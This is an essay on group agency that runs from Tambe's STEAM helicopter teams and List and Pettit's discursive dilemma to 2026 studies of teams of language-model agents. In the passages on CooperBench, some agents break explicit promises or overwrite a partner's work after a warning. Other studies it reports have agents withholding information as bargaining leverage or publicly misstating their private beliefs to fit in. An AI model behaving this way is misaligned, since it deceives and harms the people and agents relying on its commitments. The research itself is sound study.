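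STEAM, Tambe's replacement system, represents team activities explicitly. The leader announces an activity, repeating the announcement if replies don't arrive, and everyone waits to start until all the members have committed. After that, a pilot that believes the activity is achieved, impossible or irrelevant must update the team's shared beliefs before ending the activity, usually by sending a message. Large activities contain smaller ones, each with its own joint or individual intentions.

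STEAM also records how the activity depends on its members. Scouting requires both the scouts and the helicopters that wait for them, so it becomes impossible if either part fails. If the orders don't assign anyone to scout, another part of the company can volunteer. If the only scout has crashed and nobody can replace it, the company goes home.

In test runs, almost all the earlier failures disappeared, including the nine on the list. Tambe doesn't report how often the old and new versions failed, and STEAM introduced joint commitments, monitoring and the reassignment of roles together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. All 283 of STEAM's rules carried over unchanged to another team, of up to 16 transport and escort helicopters. A team of 11 simulated soccer players used only 110 of them, partly because the players often couldn't tell when a teammate had failed, for example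 in making a pass.

### When a message is worth sending

A team that announces everything soon spends most of its time on announcements, and in a battle the enemy may be listening. STEAM therefore compares the cost of a message with the expected cost of silence. A pilot sends a message when:

p × M > C

Here p is the probability that the teammates don't already know, M is the loss to the team if its members act on different information, and C is the cost of the message. As a made-up example, suppose C is 2 and there is a 10% chance that the others have missed what one pilot has seen. If the pilot has seen an enemy tank and M is 100, the expected loss from silence is 10, so the pilot reports it. If the pilot has seen a landmark on the route and M is only 5, the expected loss is 0.5, so the pilot says nothing. STEAM uses only rough values such as "low" and "high".

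Sometimes a pilot isn't sure that an event should end the activity. If d is the probability that it should, and N is the nuisance of a false alarm, the condition becomes:

d × p × M > C + (1 − d) × N

When d is small, the pilot can send a weaker message that the activity is under threat, which doesn't tell anyone to stop.

Tambe compared teams that followed these rules with "cautious" teams that always communicated and "reckless" teams that rarely did. The cautious teams completed their missions but sent at least 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless attack company got stuck on the way to the battle position. The reckless team in the transport mission managed with only one or two messages, but it no longer performed properly when Tambe made the transports late for their meeting with the escorts.

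Tambe argues that staying silent can be consistent with the theory of joint intentions, because the theory requires a commitment to reaching mutual belief and not to sending messages. This is reasonable when the others have probably seen the same thing. But under the rule, the pilot also stays silent when they probably haven't and the confusion would do little harm. The pilot then gives up on mutual belief because it isn't worth sending a message, so STEAM's agents have a weaker commitment than the theory describes.

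### How teams of language models fail

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models, which can make promises to each other in plain English, form joint intentions without special programming. In each of 652 programming tasks, two agents had to add different features to the same software, each working on its own copy. The features were compatible but usually affected overlapping code. The agents could message each other at any time, and they succeeded if their merged changes passed the tests for both features. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both 2025 models, succeeded on only 25% of the tasks, about half as often as one agent that built both features.

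Messages reduced direct conflicts between the two sets of changes but didn't raise the success rate. Some messages were vague or came too late. In other cases, agents broke explicit promises or overwrote a partner's work after a warning. *AECP* (2026), which proposes a different way for coding agents to communicate, points out that in the last two cases the agents had communicated but then acted inconsistently with what they had said. Talk of a common plan is therefore poor evidence that language models are committed to one.

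Many failures in such teams have little to do with coordination, though. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, analyzed records of seven systems and sorted what went wrong into 14 types, which fall into three classes:

- In specification failures, agents ignore the task or their role, repeat steps, or don't know when to stop.
- In misalignment between agents, they withhold information, ignore one another's input, or don't ask for clarification.
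- In verification failures, they stop too early or don't check the result properly.

An early version of the study covered about 200 runs, and a later one covered 1,642. The shares of all the failures found were similar:

| Class | About 200 runs | 1,642 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | 32.3% |
| Verification | 21.3% | 23.5% |

Joint intentions would mainly help with the middle class of failures, which is about a third of the total. A third may overstate the benefit, because the class includes agents whose actions don't match their own reasoning, a mistake an agent can also make alone. But the specification class includes not knowing when to stop, which joint responsibility was partly designed to prevent. The boundaries between classes also took some work to draw. Three annotators at first scored only 0.24 for agreement, where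 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and reached 0.88 after revising the definitions.

The systems in that study mostly shared a workspace and a component that directed the work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes further failures that arise when agents keep their information private, such as an agent never discovering that another has a needed ability.

Agents may also fail to cooperate because they don't want to. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examined 8,807 passages of private reasoning that agents wrote before acting, in a setting where they lost nothing by helping others. Several models that did badly treated information as something to bargain with. GPT-4.1-mini almost never refused to cooperate in this way, but it also did badly because it wasn't competent enough.

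Agents that are willing to cooperate can also fail to coordinate. In a game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), players can accept a penalty to reveal information safely, or use a signal whose meaning they haven't agreed on. The agents chose signals to avoid the penalty, and each reasoned that its own code was the natural one. Their codes didn't match, even though the agents did better when both succeeded.

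Explicit commitments seem to help here too. In *GenCoord* (2026), agents that act in a simulated or physical environment send each other commitments about their own work and how the partner should continue it. Commitments covering several steps raised the success rate on new tasks, and the agents had to make fewer decisions. The system checks separately whether the agents kept their commitments and whether they finished the task, which is sensible, since a pair can keep its commitments and still have planned badly.

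### Falling apart and having a goal

Commitments clearly help a group deal with surprises, but this doesn't show that a group without them has no goal. Jennings's implicit agents could diagnose a fault without any joint intention, and when nothing went wrong they started sooner than the responsible agents.

One could object that a group that falls apart at the first surprise never had a goal, because having a goal involves trying another way when the first one fails. Someone who wants to visit a friend, for example, will try the back door if nobody answers at the front. On this objection, the helicopter company that waited for a dead scout only looked as if it wanted to attack.

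The objection is right that having a goal requires some ability to adjust, but this ability needn't come from a joint intention. In the warehouse, the dispatcher can send another van if one breaks down, even though the robots have no commitments to each other. The implicit agents also stopped work on a temporary fault as promptly as the responsible ones. Each was working because it believed there was a fault, and the monitor's message removed that reason.

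A group may also fail because its members lack information. A man waiting at a station for a friend who has missed her train still wants to meet her. Similarly, if each pilot without ammunition knew only that its own supply was gone, the company had distributed knowledge that it couldn't continue, but no pilot knew this. The pilots could still care about the mission but had no way to combine what they knew.

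The kind of surprise also matters. In most of Jennings's tests, the group was supposed to abandon the job once the problem was discovered, and the waste came from agents that carried on. The selfish diagnoser that keeps looking for a vanished fault is, if anything, too persistent. High waste in these tests is therefore not evidence that a group lacked a goal.

Every team will fail in some unexpected situation. The reckless transport team coped when everyone was on time but failed when the transports were late, and a STEAM company without a replacement scout gives up and goes home. If a single failure showed that a group had no goal, no group would have one. More plausibly, the case for attributing a goal to a group gets stronger as the group can handle more of the problems it is likely to face.

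By that standard, many of the pairs in *CooperBench* are doubtful cases. Each agent saw only the description of its own feature, and it was the experimenters who wanted both. When one agent overwrites the other's work despite a warning, there is little reason to say that the pair wants both features, except on the pooled reading. But Khatua and colleagues also found a few pairs that divided up the code or negotiated who would do what. It makes more sense to say that those pairs wanted both features, largely because of what each agent intended and told the other.

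## Groups whose attitudes differ from their members' (from 2002)

Three programs have to decide whether a delivery van can cross a bridge. They agree that it can if and only if the bridge is open (p) and the van is light enough for it (q). Each program looks at the evidence and votes on p, on q, and on "p and q":

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program B | Yes | No | No |
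| Program C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority answers are inconsistent, even though each program's own answers are consistent. Suppose the group has to be consistent because another program will steer the van by the group's answers. The group can accept "p and q", which B and C reject, or it can deny p or deny q, each of which two of the three programs accept. Either way, it holds a view that most of its members reject.

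Legal scholars first noticed this pattern in courts. Suppose three judges must decide whether someone is liable for breaking a contract. Liability requires both that the contract was valid and that he breached it. A majority may accept each of these points while a majority rejects liability. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) called the general problem a discursive dilemma and proved that other ways of counting votes don't avoid it.

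### The impossibility theorem

The theorem applies to any group of at least two members that judges p, q, "p and q", and the negation "not both p and q". It assumes that each member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed. This means that for every proposition on the agenda, a member accepts either it or its negation, never accepts both, and accepts whatever on the agenda follows from the things it accepts. List and Pettit proved that no procedure for forming the group's judgments can meet all of these conditions:

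1. Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of judgments that such members could have.
2. Anonymity: the result stays the same if the members trade judgments with one another.
3. Systematicity: the group's answer on a proposition depends only on the members' answers on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
4. Collective rationality: the group's judgments are also complete, consistent and deductively closed.

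With three members, the proof is short. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters matters. In the bridge example, p, q and "not both" have two supporters each. If two supporters are enough, the group accepts all three, which can't all be true. If two aren't enough, the group doesn't accept "not both", so completeness requires it to accept "p and q". But p follows from "p and q", and the group doesn't accept p, since it has only two supporters.

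The uniform and pooled readings, applied to beliefs, are two procedures of this kind. The uniform reading requires unanimity. It meets the first three conditions and never produces a contradiction, but it leaves the three programs with no group view on any of the questions. List and Pettit expect that such a group would seldom get anything done. On the pooled reading, the group accepts whatever any member accepts, so it believes both that the bridge is open and that it is closed.

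### Letting the premises decide

A group can escape the dilemma by voting only on the premises, p and q, and accepting whatever follows from the results. The three programs would then send the van across the bridge. This procedure gives up systematicity, because the group's answer on "p and q" depends on votes on other propositions.

In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company together consider giving up a pay raise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss.

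| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the raise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the votes on the premises decide the outcome, the group gives up the raise although every worker opposes doing so. Buying the guard is then a goal of the group that no member had before the vote, and there is no assigner who wanted it either. The workers may well have a joint intention to follow the procedure, but that isn't an intention to buy a guard.

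A group could instead let one member decide everything, which gives up anonymity. Its attitudes would then be that member's attitudes, much as the dispatcher's goal was the warehouse's. Or it could require more than a simple majority. With three questions to settle, any requirement of more than two-thirds prevents contradictions, but in a group of three this means unanimity. The problem also disappears if the members can be lined up so that, for each proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, majority voting then gives the group exactly the views of the member in the middle.

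Voting on the premises also requires the members to agree on what the premises are. A member who thinks it is easier to tell whether the van can cross than whether the bridge is open might want to settle "p and q" first.

The dilemma can also arise gradually. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defense spending. In September it must vote on cutting other spending. If it wants to keep its earlier promises, its answer depends on what its members thought in January and June, and a majority may now disagree with that answer.

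### What the theorem rules out

List and Pettit conclude in *Group agency and supervenience* (2005) that a group's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes taken together, but not proposition by proposition. Suppose that in a second trio, A accepts both p and q, while B and C reject both. As with the bridge programs, only A accepts "p and q". But if each group's view on the conjunction follows from its views on p and q, the bridge programs as a group accept "p and q" and the second trio rejects it. The members' views on the conjunction therefore don't determine the group's view of it, although their views on all the questions do.

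As with the robots that voted on a route, this is true only for a fixed procedure. If the bridge programs had voted directly on "p and q", the group would have rejected it.

If a group must always have a complete and consistent set of views, the theorem rules out using the same rule for every proposition, that the group accepts it when enough members do. This is a serious problem for anyone who hoped to save the uniform reading by replacing "every member" with "most members". But the group's attitudes can still be definable. The bridge group accepts "p and q" if and only if most members accept p and most members accept q. This definition mentions only the members' attitudes, though it is correct because of the group's procedure. The theorem is therefore compatible with reducibility in Stoutland's sense, which allows a definition to mention members' actions as well as their attitudes.

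On explanation, List and Pettit compare a group's members to neurons. A person can keep the same belief while the neurons in his brain change, and explaining his behavior one neuron at a time would be hopeless. Similarly, many different patterns of votes would lead the workers to buy the guard, and a supplier who wants to predict what they will do next needs to know only what the group decided. This is a good reason to talk about the group, but it doesn't show that an explanation in terms of the votes would leave anything out.

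### Group agents as useful fictions

An obvious reply to List and Pettit is that a procedure consists of things individuals do. Somebody proposes the questions, the members vote, somebody counts the votes, and everyone goes along with the result. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, develops this reply into an argument that group agents aren't real. He starts from a principle of parsimony, that we should attribute no more mentality to a system than we need to understand what it does.

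Moen points out that members can control the outcome by choosing the questions or by voting insincerely. If B wants to keep the van off the bridge and can set the agenda, it can put only "p and q" to a vote. If the group instead derives its conclusion from separate votes on p and q, B can vote against p even though it believes p. Then only A votes for p, and the group rejects "p and q". So if the group accepts "p and q", Moen would say that B cared more about the group's answer on p than about the conclusion. On his view, the members' preferences explain the result, and attributing it to a group mind hides their influence.

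He also describes a group whose three members all believe p, but two of them vote against it to block a conclusion they dislike. The group then rejects p even though every member knows it is true. If we treat the group as a single believer, it seems to have missed the evidence.

Pettit had already replied to three versions of the claim that group agents are fictions, which Moen summarizes:

- Talk of what a group wants may be a figure of speech for what its members want.
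- It may refer to an authorized spokesman or a majority, as Thomas Hobbes thought.
- It may be a model that helps to predict behavior, as when scholars of international relations treat a country as one agent.

Pettit answers the first two by arguing that the majority's views may be inconsistent, so they can't always be the group's. He answers the third by drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that a system is an agent if we can successfully interpret it as one. On this view, if the model works, the agent is not fictional. According to Moen, List is more cautious and treats successful interpretation only as good evidence of agency.

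The first answer is convincing against anyone who equates the group's view with the majority's, but Moen doesn't do that. The answer based on Dennett will convince only those who already accept his account of agency. Moen's own argument is also limited, because it requires members who care about the group's decision. This is why he rejects the comparison with neurons, which don't vote strategically.

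Some groups of programs are more like neurons in this respect. In *SLMJury* (2026), three language models judge a solution to a problem, and a rule returns the majority verdict, or "undefined" if there is none. If a judge only answers the question, its preferences about the panel's verdict can't explain the result. The designer, who isn't on the panel, controls the agenda. We can still explain the verdict from the three judgments and the counting rule, without a group mind or strategic voting.

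These judges give one verdict per problem, so the discursive dilemma doesn't arise. It could arise if they voted separately on whether the method was right, whether the arithmetic was right, and whether the answer addressed the question. As with the workers, the panel could then approve a solution that every judge would reject.

A designer can also remove a puzzle about how group agents begin. Pettit holds that people become a group agent by undertaking to reason together as one. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how they could undertake this unless they were already a group agent. The judges don't have to, because somebody else set up the panel.

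### Companies and machines

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that companies and AI systems raise similar moral questions because both can be goal-directed agents that aren't human. He tentatively argues that some AI systems, like some companies, could be morally responsible for what they do and have limited rights. If AI systems became conscious, there might be a case for giving them a stronger moral status, though List considered this very hypothetical at the time.

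Moen thinks companies aren't real agents because their members are agents who control them. The parts of a single neural network presumably don't vote strategically, so the network could be a real agent even if a company isn't. A team of language models is harder to classify because its members may be agents themselves.

List also worries that nobody may be responsible when an autonomous system does harm. He proposes that regulators allow such systems in high-stakes settings only if their designers have made them moral or somebody has agreed to accept liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on his paper, objects that the first condition is too demanding, since moral AI is technically difficult and a system's quality can be checked in other ways. It also argues that liability agreements can plausibly fill the gap in responsibility only by relying on independently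 justified principles of group responsibility. If so, showing that a team of programs is an agent wouldn't by itself settle who should pay for the damage it causes.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Populations of language models can develop common behavior without a procedure, such as voting, that produces a group view. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, paired agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent in a pair named a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. An agent could see its own last five games, but its prompt didn't mention a population.

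The researchers measured how often the letters matched. The agents converged on a single letter with each of the four models, and within 15 rounds with three of them. Populations of up to 200 agents also converged.

Some letters won more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference. In one test with only the letters Q and M, agents based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which isn't significantly different from half, but about 56% of the time by their third. This shift came mostly from how agents reacted to failure. Agents that played M and met Q, then switched to Q and met M, went back to M 85% of the time. Agents with the opposite history went back to Q only 45% of the time.

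Flint Ashery and colleagues conclude that it is hard to deduce a collective bias by studying isolated agents. This is true if one looks only at an agent's first choice. But the bias toward M depends on how each agent responds to its history, which is also a fact about individuals. One can test this by giving a single agent a record of two failed games.

In one respect, the population behaves as though it wants M. When everyone in a Llama 3.1 population began with the less favored letter, the population switched to the other one without outside pressure. This is not enough to show that the population wants M, since a marble also returns to the bottom of a bowl, and no agent changed its letter because the population had strayed from M. Agents that always play the other letter can also overturn a convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and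 the letter.

Having *some* common letter is more plausibly a function of the agents' behavior, in Castelfranchi and Conte's sense. Matches earn points, and agents repeat the letters that match, so agreement sustains itself and benefits agents that know nothing about it. But M earns no more points than Q would, so the population's preference for M is only a regularity.

### Opinions that outlast their causes

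In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Each of 50 agents held one of the two opinions in a pair. At each step, the researchers picked an agent at random, told it all the others' opinions and asked for its own. The agents had no memory of earlier steps. The researchers measured the balance of opinion, m, which is 1 if everyone holds the first opinion, 0 if the group is evenly split, and −1 if everyone holds the second.

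For almost all models and pairs, one formula described how likely an agent was to choose the first opinion:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority, h measures its own bias toward the first opinion, and the function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. In a made-up example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, an agent in an evenly split group chooses the first opinion about 60% of the time. If 90% of the group holds the second opinion, this drops to about 6%. A large group that starts evenly split therefore tends to settle on the first opinion, but one that starts with 90% on the second tends to keep favoring the second for a long time.

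This happened with Google's Gemma 3 27B when the opinions were about gender self-identification and biological sex classification. Groups that started evenly split settled on self-identification, but groups that started with 90% of members favoring biological sex classification almost always stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the group moved to renewable energy whatever the initial split. The formula predicted which pairs of opinions could leave a group stuck on the one its members were biased against. For Gemma 3 27B, these were more than 60% of the pairs.

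Temporary members can also change a group's opinion. When the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds, the 50 ordinary agents adopted the other opinion on gender and kept it after the 35 had left. De Marzo and colleagues call this collective memory without individual memory.

Nearly every agent in a trapped group, however, states the group's opinion when asked, so the group's attitude is not independent of its members' attitudes. On the uniform reading, or something close to it, the group's opinion is the members' present opinion. It does conflict with the opinion they would tend to choose in an evenly split group. Two groups with different pasts can disagree, but only because their members now hold different opinions. The group also has no goal here, because nobody in the experiment has to act on the result and the opinion serves no common project.

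In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), the group's public position differs from most members' private beliefs. Of 20 agents discussing a policy, 16 had prompts that gave them a private belief against it and a false account of the consensus, and told them to share their thoughts while fitting in. In tests with GPT-4o-mini on 30 scenarios, conformity was between 55 and 65%, whether the group had 10 agents or 40.

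These groups of agents resemble the workers who give up a raise they all want to keep. However, the workers' procedure commits them to a decision, while the agents only mislead outsiders about what they think. The agents' behavior can also be explained entirely at the individual level, because the prompts supplied both the hidden beliefs and the wish to fit in.

Early opinions can spread through a group without any discussion. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhong and colleagues in which 100 agents rated a film one after another, each seeing the average rating so far. The early ratings pulled later ones toward them.

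### Measuring more than the sum of the parts

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for a sign that a group is more than a collection of individuals. Ten agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents received only the feedback that the total was too high or too low, with no information about the size of the group or the others' guesses. If every agent reacts to "too high" in the same way, the total swings back and forth, so the agents do better if they take different roles.

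Riedl used three kinds of prompt, with 200 groups for each. The plain prompt explained the game. The second also gave each agent a persona, with a name, a job and a personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

His main measure was synergy, which is information that several things carry together but not separately. Consider a hallway light with two switches that is on when exactly one of them is up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, seeing one switch tells you nothing about the light, but seeing both tells you everything. One of Riedl's tests computes:

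S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

V is the group's error, each X is one agent's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I(a; b) is how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. If S is positive, the group's present error provides more information about its next error than the sum of what each individual guess provides separately.

After corrections for small-sample bias, S was above zero on average with all three prompts, and the combined result was highly significant. The evidence in individual groups was weak, since only about 3.5% of them passed the usual 5% significance threshold, no more than one would expect by chance. Only the third prompt made groups of three agents carry stable information about the group's next error, but the success rate didn't differ significantly between the prompts. Synergy predicted success only in combination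 with redundancy, which is information that several agents share.

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), Riedl and Fernando Rosas propose calling a system's behavior emergent only if it has synergy about the outcomes that matter for its task. This would be better than calling a team emergent whenever it outscores a single agent. But emergence in this sense is compatible with reduction. Riedl calculates the group's error by adding up the guesses and subtracting the target, so the error can't change unless a guess or the target does. The information is in the agents' guesses taken together, much as the bridge group's answer is in the votes taken together.

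Synergy also doesn't show that a group has a goal. The hallway light has plenty of synergy but doesn't want anything, and Riedl warns against reading sophisticated cognition into the measure. His groups do have a goal on the uniform reading, because every agent is instructed that the numbers should add up to the target. Synergy is evidence about how the agents pursue that goal.

### Asking agents what they expect

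*Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) argues that behavior alone can't show whether agents share a norm. Agents that all cooperate may share expectations, may be imitating one another, or may each have found that cooperating benefits it. In the paper's experiment, 12 agents played 20 rounds of a game in groups of four. In each round, every agent received 10 points and chose how many to contribute. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the total equally among the group. An agent got back only 0.4 of each point it contributed, but if all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 16 points.

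The researchers also asked each agent privately what members typically contribute and what they ought to contribute. With four model families and ten runs per condition, asking these questions raised average contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 points. The questions helped cause the cooperation they were supposed to measure, because agents saw their earlier answers when they made later choices.

In some runs, the agents could talk before contributing. This didn't reliably raise contributions, but it brought the agents' expectations closer together. The standard deviation of their estimates of the typical contribution fell from 0.85 points in the first three rounds to 0.10 in the last three. Without discussion, it fell from 0.74 to 0.32. Agents agreed less about what members *ought* to contribute, but each still tended to adjust its next contribution toward the amount it thought members ought to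 give. Over time, they made fewer counterproposals and more often recommended keeping contributions unchanged.

Muralidharan and colleagues don't treat the reports as human-like mental states, and they didn't ask what agents expected others to expect, so their results aren't evidence of mutual belief. Still, there is a stronger case for attributing a group goal to the groups that talked than to the populations that converged on a letter. Members of the groups that talked proposed a level of contribution for the whole group, agreed to it, and changed what they did when they fell short of what they thought they should give. The letter-naming agents could do none of this because their prompts didn't mention a group.
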